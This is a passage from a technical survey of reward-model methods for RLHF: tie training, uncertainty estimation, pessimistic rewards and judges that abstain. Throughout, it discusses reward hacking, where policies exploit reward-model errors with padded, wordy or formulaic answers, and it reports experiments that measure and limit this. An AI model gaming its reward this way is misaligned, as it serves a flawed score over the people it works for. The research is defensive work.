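| Reward model used in training | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
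| With ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With ties and a pass/fail classification loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

Training on ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, yet the generator improved more. This is a counterexample to the view that only the order of answers matters. The scores of passing videos also became more concentrated, and the top videos in each group received smaller advantages, as intended.

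These measurements are only indirect evidence about reward hacking. A direct test would check whether the reward keeps rising while human judgements of the videos get worse. The motion metric is itself a reward model, and Lian and colleagues report that training against it does not remove deformities. A higher score on it is therefore weak evidence that a generator has stopped exploiting errors.

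The last row of the table suggests that developers can compress scores too much. The classification loss pushed each video's score toward one of two values and reduced the average margin between good and bad videos from 3.72 to 2.97. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the generator got worse. For a related reason, the researchers don't treat two failing videos as a tie, since the body in one may be far more deformed than the body in the other. Two passing videos may also differ in quality, so the same objection applies to them, though less strongly.

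### Testing whether a reward model treats equals equally

Ordinary benchmarks measure only whether the better answer gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a Ties test with 102 prompts that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The test score depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers.

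Suppose a reward model gives "red" 9, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. The order is correct, but red beats green by 4 while green beats brown by 1. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer red over green more strongly than green over brown. If the scores were 5, 4.8 and 1, the model would pass both checks.

The table gives published scores for some of the strongest models, all from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges may do better.

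| Reward model or judge | Average over six tests | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Allen Institute reward model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average is well behind on ties. *PoEM* (2026), a study that predicts reinforcement learning results, still used it as a target in September 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

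The Allen Institute's model is important evidence for forced choice. Malik and colleagues trained it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on chosen and rejected answers, without any ties, and it still scored 88.3 on Ties. The choice of data had a large effect. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 and 56.0 when trained on two preference datasets separately, and 87.6 when trained on both. Large and varied binary data can evidently teach a reward model to treat obviously equal answers alike. But the prompts are simple, and the right answers to a question about rainbow colours differ little in length or tone, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature it might reward.

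Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Performance correlated strongly with the benchmark's average score (0.87) but less with the Ties score. They point out that none of these tasks measures the skill that Ties tests. Picking one answer also uses only the order of the scores, so a large gap between two correct answers, such as red and green, doesn't hurt performance. The gap could matter in reinforcement learning, where its size affects how strongly the policy favors one correct answer over the others.

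Other researchers often change or omit the Ties test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts because they do not fit its evaluation. *VERA* (2026) has its judges select an answer instead of scoring every answer, so its results aren't comparable with the published ones.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score a model that rates two answers as equal. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, reports accuracy both with ties counted as errors and with ties excluded. VisionReward, which has no preference on 21% of pairs, ranks seventh when ties count as errors and second when they are excluded. Counting ties as errors also affects SoliReward's comparisons, where one rival model has an accuracy of 1.75% on matching videos to their descriptions, far below chance, because it gives so many videos identical scores. Developers who choose reward models by a benchmark that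 counts ties as errors will tend to select models that guess rather than output ties.

### Who decides that two answers are equal?

The theory of tie training assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the weights only slightly. A large language model may also change how it represents the features. The neural network and Llama experiments suggest that the main pattern also holds in models the theory doesn't cover, but both rely on correlations that the researchers built in. They don't test whether ties reduce length bias or sycophancy in a model trained on natural preference data. The language model was also small, with only 1 billion parameters.

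When the researchers presented tie training online, one reader said that changing the dataset to weaken a correlation seemed "somewhat like cheating". The reader asked how the method would handle the correlation that matters most, between being good and looking good to a fallible judge. One of the researchers replied that the method does change the dataset, but that the change is especially easy to make, because a developer only has to find pairs of equally good answers and label each pair both ways. The researcher added that even if every ordinary label reflects true quality, a model may put weight on looking good, and ties would shrink that weight. The researcher conceded that equally good pairs may be hard to find and that tie training doesn't help find them.

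A harder case arises when the labels themselves follow a quick impression. A more careful judge could find pairs that tie on close inspection, but that judge's mistakes would resemble those of the hasty one. Training on these ties can reduce a model's reliance only on features the careful judge recognizes as irrelevant, so it cannot make the model better than that judge. This argument may be sound, but it needs a real test before anyone draws conclusions.

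Training on ties can remove a reward model's preference for length beyond the judge's own bias, but it leaves that bias in place. Suppose a judge unconsciously treats 100 extra words as worth one point of quality. When two answers differ in length, this judge will call them equal if the longer one is worse by one point per 100 extra words. Training pushes the difference in reward between these answers to zero, so the model learns to trade quality for length at the same rate as the judge.

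The researchers suggest two ways to obtain many ties. Companies that let annotators declare ties but then discard them could keep them for training. Developers could also ask a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and have people or other models check the results. The second approach can vary many features at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

Two alternatives to training on ties would also weaken spurious correlations. A developer could ask which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better and train on that judgement. The researchers argue that spurious features are especially likely to distort such fine judgements, so the winners would again tend to be longer or more flattering. A developer could instead build pairs in which the better answer is shorter or less flattering. For a feature the developer can name, such a pair reduces the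 reward model's weight on that feature more than a tie does. But it keeps lowering the weight past zero, which can make the model penalise long answers, whereas a tie stops changing the weight at zero. Pessimistic rewards, another defence against reward hacking, lower the score where the reward model is uncertain and don't require ties.

Tie training also depends on what annotators mean by "neither is better". If they choose it because they can't judge, the two responses may still differ in quality. In that case, labeling the pair both ways reduces the weight the reward model gives to quality.

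## Uncertainty: estimating it and lowering the reward for it

A tie is the right label for two equally good answers, but not for a pair that the reward model can't score reliably. For such a pair, the model would have to output an estimate of how far off its scores may be. Developers can use these estimates to decide which answers people should label next. They can also lower the reward for answers with uncertain scores, which researchers call pessimism, so that the policy gains less from errors in the reward model.

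### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. On average, they give the Python answer a probability of 0.5 of beating the JavaScript answer. If all ten predict 0.5, they agree that labels would split evenly. If five predict 0.95 and five predict 0.05, the training data haven't settled the question. The standard decomposition, which *RewardUQ* also uses, separates the two cases:

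variance of the label = variance of the predictions between models + average variance of the label within each model.

The left side is 0.25 in both cases. When every model predicts 0.5, all of it is label noise (0 + 0.25). When the models split, most of it is epistemic uncertainty (0.2025 + 0.0475). More comparisons of this kind would reduce the variance between models but not the label noise.

A single model's reward margin can't reveal ignorance, although some methods take a small margin as a sign of uncertainty. Each of the five models that predict 0.95 has a large margin, and nothing in its output shows that five other equally plausible models disagree with it.

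### How a reward model can estimate what it does not know

The ten models in the example form an ensemble, which is the most common method. The mean of their scores serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so developers often let the members share most of the network. They may train many small output heads on one language model, or several sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the model. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one model. It scores the same answer many times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the scores vary.

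A Bayesian last layer replaces the many models with a formula. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of features z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The method treats the weights as unknown and asks how firmly the comparisons pin them down. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the answer is a matrix

H = λI + the sum over all comparisons of (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ,

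where λ expresses how strongly the developer expects small weights before seeing any data. The standard deviation of a score is then

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and 99 comparisons in which the answers differ by one unit in the first feature and never in the second. H is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The estimated reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 for an answer with one unit of the first feature, and 1 for an answer with one unit of the second. Uncertainty is high for features that never differed between the compared answers. H doesn't depend on which answers won, so in this version labeler agreement doesn't affect the uncertainty.

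A third kind of reward model has an output head that gives a mean and a variance for each answer's score. *RewardUQ* explains why this variance usually represents noise and not ignorance. Training fits it to the labels, and its effect is to pull the predicted probability toward 0.5. At a margin of 1, for example, two scores with a variance of 4 each give a probability of about 0.62 instead of 0.73. On unfamiliar answers, the head may output a small variance for no good reason. (Other researchers use score distributions to represent different people's preferences, a separate purpose.)

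*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) checks the spread against held-out data. Its method, UARM, outputs quantiles. An answer's true rating should fall below the 0.9 quantile 90% of the time. To train the model to predict this quantile, the loss is nine times as large when the prediction is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. If the model outputs 11 quantiles, they divide the range of ratings into ten slices, each of which should contain the true rating with probability 0.1.

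The next step is conformal calibration. For each held-out answer, the developer finds the smallest number of neighbouring slices whose narrowest block contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out answers and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 900th smallest of these counts. If that count is nine, the interval for a new answer is its narrowest block of nine slices. This interval contains the true rating with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the new answer comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The guarantee is an average over all answers. For any single answer, it holds only approximately, and only with a great deal of data and under further assumptions.

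### Why the uncertainty of the margin matters

UARM learns from numerical ratings, but most reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores, not their overall level. Suppose one model scores the Python and JavaScript answers 2 and 1, a second scores them 12 and 11, and a third scores them −8 and −9. Each answer's score has a standard deviation of 10 across the models, yet all three put Python ahead by 1.

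This freedom also makes the rule of taking the lowest score in the ensemble fail. In the example, the lowest score always comes from the third model, so the other two have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which centres every model's scores near zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that developers often overlook this step.

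Centring helps, but training still depends on the difference between two scores. If the standard deviations of the scores are s_A and s_B and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the margin is

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B.

If the two reward estimates each have a standard deviation of 1, the margin between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.9, 1.41 when ρ is 0, and 1.95 when ρ is −0.9. A margin of 1 is therefore fairly trustworthy when ρ is 0.9 but much less so in the other two cases. Errors are strongly correlated when they come from something both answers share, such as an obscure programming language that the model handles poorly. If only one answer is unusual, the errors are less likely to cancel.

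The margin's uncertainty is easy to compute. With an ensemble, the developer takes the standard deviation of the members' margins, and with a Bayesian last layer, the developer replaces z with z_A − z_B. *RewardUQ* instead puts an interval around each score and compares the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. This treats the errors in the two scores as if they always went in opposite directions, so it overstates the uncertainty of most margins.

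### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Each prediction is therefore either confident or unconfident, and either true or false. Confident false predictions do the most damage, because neither a penalty nor a filter for uncertainty will catch them.

The researchers combine the outcomes into a ranking score. If T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them, the score is

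CT / (T + 0.2 F) − CF / (F + 0.2 T).

A model that orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of the 20 it gets wrong, would score 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that is always confident would score 0.40, so a model can score higher on this measure by never expressing doubt. The researchers limit this problem by choosing, where possible, only settings whose probabilities and bounds were reasonably well calibrated on validation data.

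They compared four methods: 20 small heads on one language model, eight LoRA adapters, a DPO-trained policy with 20 dropout patterns, and a Bayesian last layer. The base models were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, the latter already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained on sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

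The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better with a Skywork reward model than with a general language model, because they depend on the base model's features. LoRA adapters and dropout, which adjust the whole network, were less sensitive to the choice of base model. Since most earlier studies started from general models, the researchers conclude that many could have got better uncertainty estimates by starting from a reward model.

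Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score. Accuracy mostly rose or levelled off with size, and confident correct predictions increased faster than confident wrong ones decreased. The study did not train a policy, so it can't show which method protects best against reward hacking.

### A reward that falls as uncertainty rises

An uncertainty estimate protects the policy only if it changes the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this. They treat an answer's reward r as random, with a distribution p that represents what the reward model has learned. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but has to pay for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach by choosing Q:

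E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p).

To find it, define a distribution Q* that is proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β). This shifts probability from high rewards to low ones. Substituting it in shows that, for any Q, the total equals

β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation uses the original distribution p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best with Q = Q*, and what remains is the pessimistic reward:

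−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If r follows a normal distribution, E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−mean/β + variance/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

mean − variance / (2β).

If β is 0.5, the penalty equals the variance. Consider one answer with a mean reward of 2.0 and a variance of 1, and another with a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.04. The penalty lowers the first answer's reward to 1.0 and the second's to 1.76, so the second now ranks higher. If both answers start out equally probable, the ideal policy without pessimism makes the first 1.5 times as probable as the second, while the ideal policy with pessimism makes the second 4.6 times as probable as the first.

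Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so there is no extra number to tune. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. If β were above 2.4, the uncertain answer in the example would again score higher. If β were 0.04, the value in the original GRPO experiments, the formula would subtract 12.5 times the variance and score the two answers −10.5 and 1.3. A moderate error in the estimated variance would then outweigh any realistic difference in quality.

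### Averages, worst cases and variance penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had earlier used three simpler rules to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the pessimistic formula. As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary from changing it much, and the reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score, which gives the minimum. When the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the mean minus the variance times 1/(2β), a multiplier that developers had previously tuned by hand.

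If eight reward models in an ensemble of ten score a suspect answer 3 and the other two score it 0, the mean is 2.4, the variance is 1.44 and the minimum is 0.

| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −4.80 |

The full formula moves from near the mean to near the minimum. The variance-penalized score stays close to it at first, then drops far below the lowest score in the ensemble, which none of the members' scores justify.

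Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. But a variance estimated from five members is also unreliable, with a typical relative error of 71%. In the earlier example, a true variance of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.3 or 1.7, which would make the reward 1.7 or 0.3. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments.

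### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues tested their three rules using a large "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained an ensemble of five small reward models on these labels, varying only the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the data. They then optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against the ensemble and scored the results with the gold model.

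One optimization method was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With n as high as 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when labels were noisy. Reward hacking did not appear with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy, because one member's large error can still raise the mean.

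Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Pessimism alone reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it. Adding a small drift penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop reward hacking, and the policy then improved much less.

An ensemble can use less than five times the computing resources of a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output heads on one shared model with 1.3 billion parameters. Over 15 passes of PPO training, gold scores fell less with the three-headed model than with a single reward model. In both studies, however, the gold scores came from another reward model, and the ensemble members differed only in details of fine-tuning.

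### Errors that all members share

An ensemble reveals an error only if its members make different errors. To find out how much those errors differ, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, for two summarization tasks and one dialogue task.

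For each task, the 25 reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They diverged when choosing among new answers. In two of the tasks, two reward models built on different language models picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models built on the same language model agreed more, but partly because they overrated the same answers. Disagreement grew as the researchers trained a policy against one of the models.

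Ensembles whose members started from differently pretrained language models beat ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members rewarded certain bad habits. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and dialogue policies overused formulaic layouts.

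The earlier analysis of spurious features explains why. More comparisons of the same kind don't correct a wrong weight on length, so ensemble members trained on them all approach the same wrong weight, and their disagreement shrinks while the error remains. If they give a padded answer a mean score of 3.0 with a variance of 0.01, the pessimistic reward at β = 0.5 is about 2.99, well above both answers in the earlier example.

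The most serious objection to pessimism is that training against a reward penalized for uncertainty pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model confidently overrates, because the penalty on those answers is almost zero. Pretraining several language models from scratch helps, but few developers can afford it at current model sizes. The methods in *RewardUQ* that need less compute all share one base model, so they are weakest against this kind of error. No estimate based only on the training data can detect a mistake that all the training data support. Detecting it takes new information, such as human labels on the policy's latest answers or tied pairs that isolate the misleading feature. Until that information is available, the drift penalty at least limits how far the policy can move from its starting point.

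### Giving uncertain answers less weight in GRPO

GRPO makes the problem worse because it measures each answer against its group's mean score. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful answer scores 8. A wordy one, full of bold type and buzzwords, scores 20 and raises the mean to 9. The useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66, so training discourages the better answer.

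UARM converts the width of each answer's interval into a noise variance. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the scores in the group, and treats what is left as real differences in quality, or "signal". Each answer's advantage is then

signal / (signal + the answer's noise variance) × (score − mean of the group) / √signal.

Suppose the wordy answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The scores have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is 25.75, which leaves a signal variance of about 18.25. The wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the useful answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.22. Training still discourages the better answer because the formula uses the ordinary mean, which the unreliable score has inflated. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean would address this. If the wordy answer's noise variance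 were 200, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the scores, and all four advantages would shrink to almost nothing, so the group would barely affect the policy.

To convert interval width to variance, the published formula divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For normally distributed errors, it should divide half the width, so the formula overstates the noise variance fourfold.

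The experiments tested predictions on three datasets with numerical ratings. The researchers kept the half of the test answers that a method was most certain about and measured how much of the variation in their ratings the reward model explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Dataset | Random half | Ordinary ensemble | Best rival | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
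| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM can evidently separate its reliable scores from its unreliable ones, though its lead over the best rival is small. The paper's abstract also reports less reward hacking, but none of the experiments trained a policy, and the paper leaves tests in reinforcement learning to future work. The calibration data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies once the policy starts producing unusual answers, where it would be most useful.

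### Keeping misleading features out of the reward

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared errors more directly. Its reward is a sum over 1,024 factors. Each factor contributes its strength in the answer multiplied by a weight that is the same for all answers, and neither number can be negative. Both are random variables, with the strengths representing noise in people's preferences and the weights representing epistemic uncertainty. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus a small penalty for moving away from a prior that favours values near zero. Most factors therefore drop out, and the researchers expect misleading ones to be among them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took only 1.3% longer.

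With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method scored 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary reward model and 65.2% for an ensemble of three. The advantage was much smaller with good data and a strong starting point, where an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model improved from 93.1% to 93.6%.

The researchers also tested length bias on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Accuracy on these pairs rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, so the reward model still preferred the worse answer most of the time.

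In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers, a separate gold model rated the ordinary reward model's choices lower as n grew, but rated the new model's choices higher. Duan and colleagues then trained two policies with PPO and reported average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. These gains are too large because the printed averages for the starting models are too low. The paper's figures for the individual benchmarks give gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first policy's gain comes from a single trivia benchmark. For the second policy, four of the five rival methods had higher averages.

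People's judgements were more favourable. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its starting model. On average they preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%, and called the rest ties. (One expert declared a tie in 6% of cases and the other in 30%, another sign of how much the threshold for a tie varies between judges.)

It is unclear how much of this has to do with uncertainty. The method doesn't lower the reward for uncertain answers, and no experiment separates the effect of the random variables from the effect of having few active factors. InfoRM, a rival method that also filters irrelevant features out of the reward model, scored almost as high on RewardBench, at 71.2%.

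### New answers that are also good

Pessimism penalizes unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad. Suppose the policy replies to the beginner by first asking what they want to build. If few answers in the training data did this, the reply's reward might have a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1. After the penalty, it would lose to a standard recommendation of Python with a mean of 1.8 and little variance. The policy would then stop producing an answer that people might have liked best.

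An experiment in a grid world, a simple simulated maze with no language model, shows how much lowering the reward for uncertainty can hurt performance. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents to reach a goal worth 10 points while avoiding traps that pay out points but don't serve the real objective. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty. In the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, visits to traps fell by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274, and mean reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha notes that a low reward is intended, since the traps supplied most of the points. But an agent that regularly reached the goal should have earned more than 1.23, so this one probably often avoided the goal too. The method also assumes that errors in the reward grow with uncertainty, which is not true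 of errors that all ensemble members share.

Pessimism still compares well with the usual alternative, the drift penalty, which discourages every departure from the starting policy, including those that the reward model can judge reliably. An uncertainty penalty does not discourage those. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, adding an uncertainty penalty let them cut the drift penalty to a twentieth and get better answers.

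The same mathematics can also favour new answers. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic counterpart to their formula,

β log E[exp(r/β)],

which for a normal distribution is mean + variance/(2β). With β = 0.5, the question about the beginner's plans would score 3.0 and the Python answer 1.84. Training a policy on such rewards would invite reward hacking. For choosing which answers to show to labelers, however, a bonus for uncertainty makes sense, and researchers already use such bonuses to explore new answers and save on labels. If labelers compare the new kind of answer with familiar ones and its variance falls to 0.1 while its mean stays at 2.0, its pessimistic reward rises to 1.9 and it wins. Without fresh labels, or another judge to decide the uncertain cases, the penalty would remain in place however good the answer was.

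## Abstention: declining to judge and passing the case on

A reward model can abstain from judging a comparison so that the developer can pass it to a slower, more expensive or better-informed judge. A penalty for uncertainty, by contrast, still gives the policy a score to train on. Abstaining is more suitable when the reward model lacks the information to pick the better answer than when the two answers are equally good, since in that case no judge can find a winner.

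### Coverage, error and the price of a verdict

A selective judge attaches a confidence to each verdict and abstains when that confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of comparisons on which it gives a verdict, and selective error is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

The best threshold depends on what mistakes and abstentions cost. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If the judge is right with probability p, a verdict has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, which means when

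p < 1 − c.

If c is 0.2, the judge should abstain when its confidence is below 0.8. A judge that is 70% sure of the Python answer has an expected loss of 0.3 if it decides, which is more than c, so it should pass the pair on. At 90% the expected loss is 0.1, so it should decide. A judge with two options is always at least 50% sure of the one it prefers, so if c is 0.5 or more it should never abstain, which makes forced choice the right rule.

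The cost c includes the next judge's mistakes. If a call to a stronger judge costs 0.05 and that judge gets 15% of the difficult pairs wrong, c is 0.2. If it gets 45% wrong, c is 0.5 and the call isn't worth making.

Many developers would rather set a limit on the error rate than a penalty for abstention, and this leads to a different threshold. The table assumes the judge's confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

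| Threshold | Coverage | Selective error | Average cost if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (forced choice) | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 5% | 0.17 |

An error limit of 20% allows a threshold of 0.6, because the confident verdicts offset the doubtful ones in the average. The cost rule applies to each comparison separately and rejects any verdict with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

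### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

LLM judges tend to be overconfident, so a developer can't just set the confidence threshold to the desired rate of agreement with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this approach with GPT-4 on comparisons from a chatbot arena, with a target of 85% agreement. With a threshold of 0.85, GPT-4 judged 95.2% of comparisons but reached the target in only 0.1% of 1,000 runs.

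Their own method chooses the threshold using 500 human-labeled comparisons. For each candidate threshold, it counts the judge's verdicts and how many disagree with the human labels. A low number of disagreements may be luck, so the method calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate at which so few would still occur 10% of the time. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it as long as the bound stays within the limit.

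Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold lets through 200 verdicts. The threshold passes with 14 disagreements (7%), where the bound is about 9.9%, but fails with 15, where the bound is about 10.5%. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 verdicts to pass.

This guarantees that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw, the judge's error rate on new comparisons stays within the limit. The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence scores are inaccurate. If the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones poorly, the judge abstains more often. But the guarantee requires the new comparisons to come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

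Jung and colleagues applied the method to a chain of three judges. Mistral-7B passes its uncertain cases to GPT-3.5, which passes its own uncertain cases to GPT-4. Each judge has a separate threshold, calibrated on the cases that earlier judges passed on. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. It reached the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 had to judge every pair, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time.

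The savings depend on the method for estimating the judges' confidence. Prompting each model five times, with examples that imitate different annotators, made the chain 2.8 times as expensive as prompting GPT-4 once per pair. Prompting each model only once made the chain about a third cheaper than GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

The researchers also collected several human labels for each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority's answer where the chain gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% where it abstained. Some of the abstentions were therefore on pairs that people disagree about, which a stronger judge can't settle.

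*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less strict test. If the limit is 10%, each wrong verdict in the calibration set counts as +0.9 and each correct one as −0.1, and the total must be −1 or lower. A threshold with 200 verdicts can then pass with 19 mistakes, whereas the method of Jung and colleagues allows 14. The guarantee is weaker, because it covers the average over many calibration sets, and the error rate with any particular set may exceed the limit. One step of the published proof also looks doubtful. It equates the average loss on new comparisons with the average over a pool that includes the calibration set, although the method picks the threshold to fit that set.

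The experiments still support the method. With four open models as judges and three benchmarks, average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, under the 10% limit, and coverage ranged from 25% to 98%. The researchers left out all comparisons that people had called a tie.

Noisy labels greatly reduce coverage under such a strict limit. When the researchers flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 2.2%. Even a perfect judge would then appear wrong 10% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another far more often than that, so a developer who wants a 10% limit probably needs several labels per calibration pair.

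In a later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same three researchers (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) have a model judge whether single answers to factual questions are correct. If the model is uncertain, it receives three web search results and judges again, and it abstains only if it is still uncertain. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged answers to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, with an error limit of 20%. Search raised its coverage from 7% to 82%. But in 14–29% of cases, the search results made the judge less certain.

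Their guarantee holds with 95% confidence for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The main procedure instead searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The proof doesn't account for this search, so the researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for it. The error rate stayed within the limit in every setup they tested.

| Method and test | What the guarantee covers | Error limit | Coverage | Actual error |
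|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, three judges, chatbot arena | At least 90% of calibration sets | 15% | 63.2% | 14.2% |
| *SCOPE*, Llama-3.1-70B, chatbot arena | The average over calibration sets | 10% | 58.3% | 9.9% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Qwen3-8B, NQ-Open | At least 95% of calibration sets, for thresholds fixed in advance | 20% | 82% | 18% |

The rows don't rank the methods, since the judges, tasks and limits all differ.

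### One uncertain comparison during training

These three methods evaluate finished answers. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that passes uncertain comparisons to a strong LLM judge while the policy is training.

Suppose the policy has written four replies to the beginner. They recommend Python, JavaScript and Scratch, and the fourth asks what the beginner wants to build. The training method, a relative of GRPO called RLOO, compares each reply's score with the mean score of the other three. This is the same as averaging three margins:

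advantage of Python = [(r_Python − r_JavaScript) + (r_Python − r_Scratch) + (r_Python − r_question)] / 3.

Training needs only the difference in score between two answers, so the researchers replaced the usual reward model with one that reads both answers and predicts which one people prefer. This is an ordinary classification problem. It also avoids single scores, whose uncertainty is hard to interpret because their overall level is arbitrary.

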